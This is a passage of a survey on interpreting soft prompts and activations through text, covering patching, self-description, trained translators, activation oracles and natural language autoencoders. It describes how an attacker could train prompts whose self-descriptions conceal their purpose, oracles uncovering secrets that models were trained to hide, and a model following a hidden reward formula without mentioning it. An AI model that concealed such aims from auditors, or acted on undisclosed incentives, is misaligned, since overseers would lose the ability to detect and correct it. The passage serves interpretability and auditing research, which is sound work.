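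Ju and colleagues prove that some weighted sum of word embeddings is always at least as close to the soft prompt vector as the nearest single word embedding is. This is easy to satisfy because BERT-base, the model they used, has 30,522 tokens but embeddings of only 768 numbers, so the embeddings almost certainly span the whole space. If they do, every vector, including random noise, is an exact weighted sum of them.

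The sum is also not unique. In the toy vocabulary, the vector $(2,\,0.5)$ equals "good" plus a quarter of "film", which suggests film reviews. It also equals two thirds of "good" plus one sixth of "London", which suggests travel.

Ju and colleagues combine two losses to choose among the possible sums. One is the distance between the sum and the soft prompt vector. The other gives more weight to words that individually make the model produce outputs similar to the soft prompt's. They also forbid negative weights and allow only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's data.

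They checked the method on three ordinary prompts of three words each, so they knew the right answers. Six of the nine words received more than 20% of the weight at their position, but "drama" received 4.5%, "cat" 1.3% and "exactly" 0.9%. The method gave more weight to the near-synonyms "film" and "completely" than to "drama" and "exactly", and it returned a jumble for "cat". It can therefore miss the correct word even when the input is ordinary text.

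The mixtures worked well as replacements for trained vectors on some tasks. A soft prompt of three vectors classified film reviews with 78.4% accuracy, its mixture with 75.2%, and its nearest words with 49.9%. For news topics, the figures were 86.5%, 74.2% and 49.6%. The gap between the mixtures and the nearest words shows how much accuracy depends on giving the model a blend.

The mixtures may be more useful as descriptions. The word "taste" had a high weight in the mixture for film reviews, which suggested that the soft prompt responds to praise of any kind. When Ju and colleagues added a sentence about food with the opposite sentiment to each review, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 52.3%. For a soft prompt trained on the full dataset, it fell from 86.9% to 2.5%. But they didn't run the same test with a handwritten prompt or another classifier, so it's unclear how much of this weakness is specific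 to the soft prompt.

### What texts have and haven't matched

The closest matches are for targets that were originally text, so a perfect match exists. On classification tasks, where the model chooses among a few labels, texts found by search achieved roughly 60 to 75% of the soft prompt's gain in accuracy. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues trained have to influence thousands of choices in a long chain of reasoning, and for these the evidence is much less favourable to text.

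One instruction told the model to question and check each intermediate result before moving on. It closed 2.1% of the gap, and a longer version closed 1.6%. A neutral request to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%. The untrained soft prompt, which consisted of the embeddings of 256 randomly chosen tokens, closed 2%, so the instructions to check did no better than random tokens. Nearest-word projection would probably do no better either, since at least 84% of the trained vectors were still nearest to their starting token.

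The way the soft prompt works may explain part of the difficulty of finding an equivalent text. It acts mainly through the tokens of the reply, which attend to it directly. When Zhang and colleagues let only those tokens attend to it, 80% of its improvement remained. They then replaced what each reply token received from the soft prompt at one early layer with the average across those tokens, and only 28% of the improvement remained. The soft prompt thus supplies different information at different points in the reasoning, which a general instruction to be careful may not do.

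A longer text might do the same job. Several worked solutions by the stronger model would show when it stops to check and how it continues, and they would fit easily into the context window. Zhang and colleagues did not try this. They also did not report whether their instructions improved accuracy, which could happen even if the model did not choose the same words as the stronger model.

The classification and reasoning results therefore differ in how the texts were found as well as in the behaviour tested. For classification, programs searched through many candidate texts, while for reasoning, people wrote a few instructions by hand. A token search on the mathematics prompt would take a lot of compute, because scoring each candidate means running the model over solutions of up to 32,768 tokens. Shorter soft prompts might be easier to match with text, and they can still improve accuracy.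 In a separate test, prompts of two vectors recovered 51% of the stronger model's advantage in accuracy, and prompts of eight recovered 74%.

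## Can the model itself say what a soft prompt means?

One can ask the model what a soft prompt means instead of searching for a text to replace it. Models have answered correctly for simple classification tasks and short instructions, sometimes word for word. They have also answered with an invented etymology and with the names of people who don't exist. A model's description of a soft prompt is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing.

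### Copying a soft prompt into a question

It is harder to ask a model about a soft prompt than about a word. Someone can ask what "brief" means without getting a brief answer, because ordinary text contains many sentences about words. A soft prompt has no name to use in the question, and if its vectors are placed before the question, the model may follow them while it answers.

Ramati and colleagues get around part of this problem with patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Their method, InSPEcT, builds on Patchscopes, a general patching framework that Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024. To describe a prompt of seven vectors, the model first processes those vectors alone, and the program stores the seven activations at some layer $\ell$. The same model then processes an ordinary text prompt. This text lists a few unrelated tasks with their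 answer labels, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", and ends in seven placeholder letters, "x x x x x x x". At a layer $m$, the program overwrites the placeholders' activations with the stored ones:

$$x_i^{(m)}\leftarrow p_i^{(\ell)},\qquad i=1,\dots,7$$

Here $p_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of the $i$-th soft vector in the first run, and $x_i^{(m)}$ is the activation of the $i$-th placeholder in the second. Above layer $m$, the model processes the copied activations instead of those from the row of x's. The text so far is a list of task descriptions, so the model is likely to continue with another one. If the copied activations contain information about the soft prompt's task, the new description should reflect it.

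### How accurate the descriptions were

Ramati and colleagues used the five classification tasks from the waywardness experiments and reported results for Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The 2025 version of their paper adds Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. For each task, they trained prompts of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, each from three random starting points. They also saved unfinished versions during training, which let them compare bad prompts with good ones.

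Each description received two scores. The class rate is the share of the task's answer labels that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 measures the description's word overlap with a correct reference description, ignoring function words such as "the" and "of". For example, one prompt of 14 vectors produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", and one reference is "Is the sentiment of this sentence positive or negative?" Three of the description's five remaining words appear in the reference, and three of the reference's four appear in the description, so the ROUGE-1 F1 score is 0.67. The program compares each description with eight to ten references and keeps the highest score.

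The best descriptions scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ROUGE-1 and named every label. Both scores rose with the soft prompt's accuracy on its task, and longer prompts gave better descriptions. Ramati and colleagues suggest that longer prompts pack fewer features into each vector. The pattern was similar in Llama 3, except that scores dropped slightly among the most accurate prompts, probably because some of those had only seven vectors. The paper leaves TREC out of its results because the prompts for it were inaccurate and their descriptions poor. Those poor descriptions fit the trend, but leaving TREC out removes the method's clearest failure from the results.

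High scores don't guarantee a good description. Four graduate students rated 218 descriptions for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings broadly agreed with ROUGE-1 (rank correlation 0.66). But of the 36 descriptions that scored above 0.8, the students gave 18 a rating of 2 and only four the top rating. The class rate doesn't drop when a description adds wrong classes, so a list of news topics that wrongly includes politics and entertainment can still get a perfect score for AG News.

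None of the example tasks in the second prompt concerned news topics or film reviews, so the correct labels did not come from them. Ramati and colleagues also removed the examples, leaving only placeholders. A soft prompt for AG News then produced "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" and a long list of further topics, and one for film reviews produced a remark that the reviewer seemed very positive about the movie. The subject evidently came from the vectors, and the examples mostly set the format.

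Descriptions of the SST-5 prompts often named only "good", "bad" and "neutral", although the task has five grades. The prompts still made the model use "terrible", one of the omitted labels. In Ramati and colleagues' figures, the model with these prompts answered "terrible" for 43% of the reviews with that label and "bad" for 50%. This complicates their suggestion that the prompts had not learned the full scale, which would help explain the prompts' accuracy of only 50 to 60%.

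### Choosing among 1,024 pairs of layers

The result depends heavily on the two layers $\ell$ and $m$. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 choices for each, or 1,024 pairs. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most pairs produce nonsense and that neither the paper nor its code specifies which to use. Trying every pair took about 25 minutes per task on one high-end graphics processor.

Kongsomjit and colleagues chose pairs by comparing the descriptions with the correct answer. An auditor with a stranger's soft prompt has no correct answer to compare with, and a search this large can find a good description by luck. Suppose a pair of layers has only a 0.5% chance of mentioning both "positive" and "negative" when the vectors contain no information about sentiment. The chance that at least one of 1,024 pairs does so is

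$$1-0.995^{1024}\approx 99.4\%$$

if the pairs are independent, which they aren't quite. Chance would not explain why descriptions improve as prompts become more accurate, provided Ramati and colleagues gave the poor prompts the same search as the good ones. Running the full search on untrained vectors would measure how much luck contributes.

Kongsomjit and colleagues tested InSPEcT on the original tasks, using the best pair of layers for each, and confirmed that it can name every label for two-grade film reviews, news topics and subjectivity, but it found only three of five labels for SST-5 and one of six for TREC. They then tried it on about 550 new tasks with five labels each, using a single pair of layers for all of them, and it found no labels. For a task about musical instruments, the model repeated an example task from the second prompt, that of deciding whether Shakespeare or Marlowe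 wrote a text.

That comparison puts InSPEcT at a disadvantage, since the best pair may differ between soft prompts. Kongsomjit and colleagues were also comparing it with their own method, a separately trained translator. They chose the fixed pair using only 50 tasks because a full search would have taken about 95 days. In another test, they used InSPEcT's descriptions as prompts on varied language tasks. The descriptions kept 13% of the soft prompts' performance, and fewer than half of them did at least as well as a generic request to predict the output.

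Kongsomjit and colleagues also question whether a soft prompt has to be accurate to be readable. Their translator recovered all five labels from a prompt that classified only 41% of sentences correctly. The labels were "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow", which even people would find hard to tell apart. The prompt may have specified the task correctly even though the model could not do it well.

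### Descriptions that predict biased answers

An auditor can easily check a class label, but learns little from it that a few trial runs wouldn't show. Ramati and colleagues also looked for something less visible, accidental patterns in the SNLI dataset, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one of these patterns, the second sentence follows from the first disproportionately often when the pair contains the word "outside".

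Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors each on SNLI and saved versions over eight passes through the data. In the text before the placeholders, they asked which features the task uses to classify each label. They counted how often the descriptions contained words from a published list of the dataset's five most biased words per label. These words appeared more often from early in training, while frequent words and randomly chosen words from the descriptions appeared slightly less often.

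To find out whether the words revealed anything about behaviour, they measured how far the model overused the associated answer:

$$\text{bias}=\text{share of predictions with that answer}-\text{true share}$$

If one sentence follows from the other in 65% of the pairs that contain "outside", and the model predicts this for 70% of them, the bias is five percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the description mentioned the biased word, and close to zero on average when it didn't.

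This is better evidence that the descriptions draw on the vectors than the class labels are. These soft prompts make the model answer with one of three labels, so a word like "outside" cannot come from imitating the answers. But training time might explain part of the link between the descriptions and the bias. Longer training may add more of these words to the descriptions and make the predictions more biased, even if no description reveals its own prompt's bias. The reported p-value, about 3 in 100 billion, does not rule this out, because many of the cases come from successive versions of the same ten prompts. A comparison of fully trained prompts with different biases would be more convincing. The test also relied on a list of suspicious words, which an auditor of an unfamiliar dataset would not have.

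### Asking what a new word means

A trained vector is easier to ask the model about when it is added to the vocabulary as a new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* calls this neologism learning and argues for it on the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Its example is the Go program AlphaGo, whose move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised top players. If a general concept lay behind the move, people had no word for it. The paper acknowledges that existing words may be able to describe any such concept, but argues that the description could be long and cumbersome.

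Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 4B. They placed a new word in requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer" and trained only its embedding, using 2,100 examples for each of seven traits. The loss rewarded answers with the trait and penalized the model's usual answer to the same question. They initialized the embedding as a copy of the one for "accurate" for the three traits about length and the one for "single" for the other four.

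Hewitt and colleagues asked the model what the new word meant, although none of the training examples described the trait. They supplied the first words of its reply, such as "___ responses are characterized by", so that it would give a description. For the word trained on wrong answers, the model continued with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

To test such descriptions, they put the description in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far it moved the model's answers towards the training answers. They call this plug-in evaluation:

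$$\frac{\text{score with the description}-\text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training answers}-\text{usual score}}$$

The model's usual answers average 787 words, and the short training answers average 90. Asking for a "precise" answer lowers the average to 451 words, which closes 48% of the gap. The table gives the results on 100 new questions. For the middle column, Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger Google model, turned Gemma's replies into an instruction.

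| Trait | New word (%) | Instruction written from self-descriptions (%) | Best one-word synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | "voluminous", 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | "identical", 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | "statement", 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | "single", 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | "unparalleled", 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | "nonfunctional", 44 |
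| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | "tiny", 24 |

On average, the instructions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 92% for the trained words. This is strong evidence that the self-descriptions contain information about what the words do, but weaker evidence that the model can state the meaning clearly, because Gemini had 12 replies to work with and could also infer the trait from how they were written.

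A high score doesn't mean that the description and the word have the same effect, either. For wrong answers, the instruction told the model to reply with a random word, a string of characters or misspelled fragments. The instruction scores 127% because such replies are very wrong. But the training answers came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed replies, and random characters are a different kind of failure. A measure that compares whole distributions, such as the KL divergence, would show this difference.

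### Synonyms that only work for models

Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model for synonyms. Some were obvious, such as "lengthy" for the word that produces long answers. Others, which they call machine-only synonyms, make little sense to a person but have some of the same effect on the model. For instance, asking for an "unrivaled" answer closes 25% of the gap for flattery.

"Lack" came from an informal test with a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms, the model first wrote, falsely, that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". It then listed ten synonyms, including "no", "lack" and "absence", and none of them relates to sentences or length. But when Hewitt and colleagues asked for a "lack" answer, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never processed the trained embedding, the median fell from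 37 sentences to 4. So the effect isn't limited to Gemma, although both models come from Google.

Some of these synonyms probably describe the word training started from. The word trained for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The trained word closed the whole gap, but none of these synonyms closed more than 5% of it. The synonyms for the flattery word include "unique", and those for the wrong-answers word include "small" and "tiny", which are also close to "single". Gemini's instruction for the "like" word also begins with a request for a solitary tone. As with nearest-word projection, a reader can't easily separate what training added from what was already in the starting word.

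The scores for synonyms also need a baseline. "Accurate", the untrained starting word, closes 27% of the gap for short answers, and "corresponding" closes 31%. Gemma may write less when asked for any particular kind of answer. The 36% for "exact" is only slightly above those two scores, but the 58% for "identical" is well above them. Testing each synonym alongside random adjectives would show which ones have a special relation to the trained word.

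### Whether the new words behave like words

If a trained vector means something to the model, it should work in new sentences and combine with other words. Hewitt and colleagues tested this for five of the traits. Words trained only in "Give me a ___ answer" closed 101% of the gap in that sentence, but 75% on average when the request could be phrased in other ways. When a request contained two new words, such as one for flattery and one for single-sentence answers, the words closed only 52% of the gap.

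Training each word in ten differently worded requests and six negated ones raised these figures to 96% and 76%. When someone asked for an answer without the trait, the model avoided it 89% of the way, up from 76%. The embedding behaved more like a word after training in more kinds of sentence, but this training also ran for about ten times as many steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

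### Training a soft prompt inside a sentence

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* applied a similar idea to soft prompts for Gemma 3 4B in April 2026. It trained the vectors to imitate the model's behaviour under a known instruction, so the self-descriptions could be compared with that instruction.

The researcher first trained vectors in the usual place, before the user's message. These included the four vectors for "Be concise." that closed 97% of the KL gap and had "London" among their nearest words. The model described the vectors poorly. Its best answer was that the user wanted a concise summary of the initial instruction, and another was "Rewrite."

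The researcher then trained the vectors inside short sentences, which the post calls contextualization. At each step, the program picked a frame such as "Be ___.", "Act ___.", "Please ___." or "You should ___." and put the four vectors in the blank. The vectors trained this way closed 99% of the KL gap, so they imitated the instruction about as well as the earlier ones. The model described them much better, as "Be concise.", "Concise." and "Please be brief and concise."

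A second target was an instruction to respond in Spanish. When the vectors came before the message, the model wrote every description in Spanish, but when they were in a frame, it answered in English with "Please respond in Spanish." and "Speak in Spanish."

A frame that begins with "Be" already supplies the command, so the vectors only have to encode what should follow it. This probably makes the vectors easier for the model to describe, but it also makes the "concise" test easy. The target was "Be concise." and one of the frames was "Be ___.", so a vector close to the embedding of "concise" would have worked very well. The Spanish target is more informative because its description doesn't simply complete that frame.

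### Looking for the same features inside the model

The post also uses sparse autoencoders to compare what happens inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a list of thousands. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active, so a list of active features roughly indicates what an activation represents.

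The researcher first measured how well existing autoencoders for Gemma could rebuild the soft prompts' activations at four layers. The largest differences appeared at layer 17, in the middle of the network. There, the error for the ordinary "concise" prompt, placed before the message, was roughly 50 times as large as for random tokens. The error for the framed version was close to that for random tokens. The ordinary prompt had thus put the model into a state very unlike those that text produces, even though the outputs were nearly right.

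The next comparison counted the features that each soft prompt shared with the written instruction at that layer.

| Target | Features active for the instruction | Shared by vectors before the message | Shared by vectors in a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Respond in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |

For "concise", the 36 shared features include ones labelled "conciseness / summary" and "length / brevity". The five that the ordinary prompt shared mostly detect anomalies and noise. Framing made the internal state more like the instruction's, but most of the instruction's features stayed inactive. Only 36 of 532 (7%) were shared in this case, and 27 of 210 (13%) in the other, so the post's claim that framing recovers the features of the original instruction holds for only a small share of them.

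Some of the shared features may also come from the frame. By layer 17, attention has mixed information from "Be" or "Please" into the positions that follow. One feature that appeared with every framed prompt detects the position of a command verb, and any word in that gap might activate it. The post reports no comparison with an unrelated word in the same frame. The features are also an unreliable guide to any activation that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, as it did for the ordinary "concise" prompt. That prompt might represent conciseness in a form the autoencoder never learned to recognize.

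### A behaviour with no known wording

For the third target, the researcher used a steering vector instead of a written instruction. Adding this vector shifts Gemma from the role of a helpful assistant towards that of a literary narrator. When asked to describe a perfect morning, the steered model wrote about sea damp on the window and a whisper of salt. Almost surely, no text produces the steered activations exactly, and nobody knew of an instruction that produces the same behaviour.

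The soft prompts imitated this target less closely, with the ordinary version closing 76% of the KL gap and the framed version 66%. Asked about the ordinary prompt, the model mixed instructions with narration in the same literary style. One answer was to write in the style of a poem it attributed to William Blake. Asked about the framed prompt, it gave four short commands. One was "Emulate J.G. Ballard." The others were to use a gloomy narrator who is very conscious of himself, to speak for someone named Iaeb Jagthos, and to be like "a Bijagalese windjammer".

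Ballard was a real novelist, and his name is a reasonable guess at the style. Iaeb Jagthos and the Bijagalese windjammer appear to be invented. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* suggests that the model invents a name when no real one fits. A reader can learn from the invented names that the prompt calls for a persona, but not what that persona is like. The post does not report running any of these descriptions as prompts, although doing so would show how much of the steered behaviour "Emulate J.G. Ballard" can reproduce.

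The feature comparison is inconclusive. Steering activated 3,579 features, including all 21 that were active under the ordinary prompt and 73 of the 92 active under the framed prompt. The framed prompt's larger overlap may mostly reflect its larger number of active features. Neither prompt activated the steering vector's strongest features, which respond to words such as "hypnotic", "childlike" and "decadent". The framed prompt activated features for proper nouns and literary self-reference, which fits the answers about named characters, but a frame such as "Be ___" may itself favour a person or a character.

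All this comes from one researcher's post, which covers one model and three targets and gives no figures for how much the results vary between training runs. The researcher calls the evidence preliminary. The contrast between the two kinds of training is large enough to be worth following up, and repeating the experiment would take few resources.

If the result holds, it could help an auditor examine a suspicious soft prompt that someone else trained. The auditor could train a framed soft prompt to imitate the suspicious one, as the researcher did with the steering vector, and ask the model about the copy. The model's description would cover only what the copy learned to imitate on the auditor's questions, so it could easily miss a rare behaviour, such as marking down a few job applicants.

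### Describing a prompt and obeying it

When the model answered in Spanish, it was obeying the soft prompt while describing it. The answer showed what the prompt did, but so would an answer to any other question. After writing a few Spanish words, the model can also infer the instruction from its own text, without special access to the vectors. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar with the "like" word. Gemini may have noticed how often Gemma used "like" in its replies, since its instruction asks for informal fillers such as "like" and "you know?"

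Their questions even make this more likely. Each question about the new word is followed by the phrase from training, "Give me a ___ answer", to make sure the word has its usual effect. The model then has to talk about the word and follow it in the same reply. For a trait such as brevity, describing the word and following it are hard to tell apart, because the reply "Concise." does both.

The problem is more serious when the prompt affects honesty. If a model fully followed a prompt to give wrong answers, it would also describe that prompt wrongly, and a prompt to refuse could make it refuse to explain. Gemma's description of the word for wrong answers was roughly right, so this doesn't always happen. But an attacker could train vectors to hide their purpose by adding a loss term that rewards harmless answers to questions about their meaning. None of these experiments tried this. Khashabi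 and colleagues did the equivalent for nearest words with little loss of accuracy, so a model's harmless description of a stranger's soft prompt deserves the same caution as harmless nearest words.

Plug-in evaluation protects against some of these errors, because an invented description usually won't reproduce the behaviour. But it misses effects that nobody measures, and it can reject a true description. Ramati and colleagues note that a description that identifies the task doesn't necessarily make the model produce the right labels. They also don't consider any single description fully faithful, because the model samples its words at random, so they look for patterns across several descriptions.

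A different test would show whether the descriptions depend on the vectors. An experimenter could collect the model's descriptions of many soft prompts, including untrained ones, and have a judge match each description to the behaviour of its prompt. If the judge did no better than chance, the descriptions would be plausible inventions. Ramati and colleagues propose a stricter test for future work, in which an experimenter edits a description, converts it back into vectors and checks whether the model's performance changes accordingly.

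## Can another model be trained to translate vectors into text?

A trained translator can usually identify the task that a soft prompt was made for, but no one has shown that it can describe how the prompt makes a model do that task. Researchers have also trained models to describe activations in general, and one method tests each description by rebuilding the activation from it. All these tools produce fluent text whatever vector they receive, so a reader needs to know how much of the text depends on the vector and how much the tool would have produced anyway.

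### Learning from known soft prompts

Training a translator takes many soft prompts, each with a correct description. No such collection existed, so Kongsomjit and colleagues made two. For the larger one, they used a language model to generate 5,500 sets of five related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software, and 100 sentences for each label. The researchers then trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on each set to make Llama 3.1 8B sort the sentences by label. With these prompts, Llama labeled an average of 74% of new sentences correctly.

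The translator started as another copy of Llama 3.1 8B. It receives the 20 vectors in place of token embeddings and has to write the five labels. Training used 90% of the soft prompts and adjusted a small set of added weights to make the correct list more probable. On the remaining prompts, the translator named 80% of the correct labels (its recall). Its F1 score, which also penalizes wrong labels, was 0.68.

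One of these prompts sorted sentences about the drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar. The translator wrote "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo". It found every label, but only five of its eight words were correct, so its precision was 0.625 and its F1 score was

$$\frac{2\times 1\times 0.625}{1+0.625}\approx 0.77$$

The three extra instruments suggest that the translator was partly guessing. The labels in a set are closely related by design, so a language model that has written "piano" and "violin" can easily produce "guitar" as well. A recall of 0.80 doesn't mean, then, that the translator read four out of five labels from the vectors. One could measure how much guessing contributed by giving two correct labels to a copy of Llama that hasn't been trained to translate vectors and asking it for the other three.

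The translator also worked on soft prompts for the five classification tasks from earlier studies. The translations included every label for four of the tasks and five of the six question types for the fifth, TREC, though again with many extra words.

The other collection covers more varied work, such as summarizing, translating and writing questions. Its 539 training tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public dataset of tasks with written instructions. A second translator learned to produce those instructions from the soft prompts. To reduce overfitting, it trained on ten paraphrases of each task's instructions. Its descriptions were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and gives identical texts a score of 1. On unseen tasks, they scored 0.238, compared with 0.143 for InSPEcT, the patching method that relies on the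 untrained model.

A good description can score low because there are many ways to word an instruction. In one task, the model picks the better of two options to fill a blank. The translator described this as identifying the correct answer from the given options and returning "A" or "B", which is close enough. Wrong descriptions are as fluent as right ones. For a task where the model decides whether one sentence could be the cause of another, the translator gave the right labels, "plausible" and "not plausible", but described the task as judging explanations of plot holes. For a prompt that grades film reviews, it described sorting sentences into invitations, requests to retweet and information.

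### The labels say what the task was

Kongsomjit and colleagues also ran the descriptions as prompts. The translator wrote ten descriptions for each task, and the researchers chose the one that worked best on the training examples. With the chosen descriptions, the model's outputs on new examples averaged 0.22 on ROUGE-L, compared with about 0.70 with the soft prompts, so the text kept about 32% of the performance. About 84% of the descriptions did at least as well as a generic request to predict the output. The descriptions also worked in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, scoring higher than in Llama.

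Most of the missing 68% is probably due to the human-written instructions used as labels, rather than to the translator. Those instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so even a translator that reproduced them perfectly would fall far short of the soft prompts. Each soft prompt was trained on 450 examples and evidently captured information missing from the instructions. Part of this information may be the exact form and length of the expected answers, which strongly affect ROUGE-L.

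The instructions are therefore poor labels for a soft prompt. They describe the task, but an auditor wants to know what the prompt makes the model do. Suppose two soft prompts are trained for judging whether one sentence follows from another. One makes the model compare the sentences, and the other makes it rely on accidental clues, such as the word "outside". Both have the same label, so training teaches the translator to give them the same description and ignore the difference the auditor is looking for.

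Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator's output describes the task, not how the prompt solves it. They suggest building new tasks from known steps, such as counting negative words, and using the list of steps as the label. This would help only if the soft prompts solved the tasks by those steps, which someone would have to check separately. The translator also works for only one base model. Preparing a translator for another model, including the soft prompts to train it on, takes about three days on similar hardware.

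### Asking an oracle about activations

Labels are easier to obtain for activations that come from text, because the text shows what they should contain. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used this to train models that answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the number of a layer, a row of placeholders and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, just after the second layer, the program adds one of the activations, $v_i$, to the oracle's own activation, $h_i$:

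$$h_i' = h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The formula rescales the added vector to the length of $h_i$, so the oracle receives its direction but not its original length.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the instructions a chat model had received, for example what tone the model was using. In others, it had to answer yes/no questions about a text. In the rest, it had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

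Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to play Taboo, a game of giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never received activations from such models, and the prompts contained no clue to the word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions that it was trained not to reveal. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than the simple trick of starting a user message with words such as "The secret is" and letting the model finish it.

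The question can also influence the answer. When researchers at Anthropic trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### A word the oracle fails to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model being examined can make it worse at finding what that model hides. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon". They trained one oracle on the original Qwen3 and others on the Taboo models, then asked each oracle for the secret words. The results below are for models that cooperate by giving hints and were fine-tuned only on the game.

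| Oracle trained on | Exact word (%) | Exact word or close in meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A model with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
| A model with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

These rates are much higher than the 21% for Gemma, probably in part because 90% of the Gemma models' training data was ordinary chat, which makes a secret harder to detect. For models that refused to discuss the secret, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another.

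Although the oracle failed to report the secret word, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one concept in an activation, could still find the word inside it. The oracle lost the word in its middle and late layers, on the way to an answer. This may have happened because the word's trace was present in every training example, so it never helped the oracle choose between answers and training did not reward reporting it.

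A translator for soft prompts could develop the same kind of blind spot. Every prompt in Kongsomjit and colleagues' larger collection makes the model reply with a single label, but none of the training descriptions mentions this. If all the training prompts also shared a harmful effect that the descriptions omitted, the translator would learn to omit it too.

### From an activation to text and back

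Natural language autoencoders don't need a description of what each activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them at Anthropic for three Claude models. Each autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study:

$$h\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{verbalizer}\ }\;z\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{reconstructor}\ }\;\hat h$$

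The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs describing it, $z$. The reconstructor computes a vector $\hat h$ from this text alone. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, and a trained linear map converts its last activation into $\hat h$. Training minimizes the average of $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$.

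The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, with descriptions as input and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer has to use reinforcement learning, because a choice of words can't change in small steps. In the open versions, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to the best reconstructions more likely.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the verbalizer wrote garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During reinforcement learning, they also penalized the verbalizer for moving away from its earlier way of writing.

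The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 3 for a text about films and −3 for a text about news. The second is 1 if the model is answering honestly and −1 if it isn't. When all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0), and the average squared distance from it is $3^2+1^2=10$. If a description mentions only the topic, the best reconstruction is (3, 0) or (−3, 0), with a squared error of 1. The score is

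$$1-\frac{1}{10}=0.9$$

This description explains 90% of the variance and leaves out whether the model is honest. A description that mentioned only honesty would score 0.1.

After the training on summaries, the autoencoders for Claude typically scored 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

One of the two networks turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into nearly the same vector. But the text is not a textual preimage, because a network trained for the purpose converts it into the activation, not the original model. If the original model received the text as a prompt, it would have the activations that come from reading a description, not the activation described.

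A description can score higher without explaining the vector any better. About 3,900 tokens are enough to write out the numbers in any stored activation of Llama 3.1 8B, and a reconstructor that converted the digits back would score 1, but a reader would learn nothing from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, too few to hold all the numbers, but they could still contain a code that human readers wouldn't understand. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly, so most of the information appears to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

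Scores of 0.6 to 0.8 leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Much of that may be detail that doesn't affect the output, such as the exact wording of an earlier sentence. But it may also include something important that varies little, like honesty in the example above. The disguised soft prompts that Khashabi and colleagues trained relied entirely on small departures from ordinary word embeddings to do their task. A more informative test would replace $h$ with $\hat h$ in the model and measure the KL divergence between the original and new outputs.

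Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one activation from those instructions, changed "reward" to "penalty" and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

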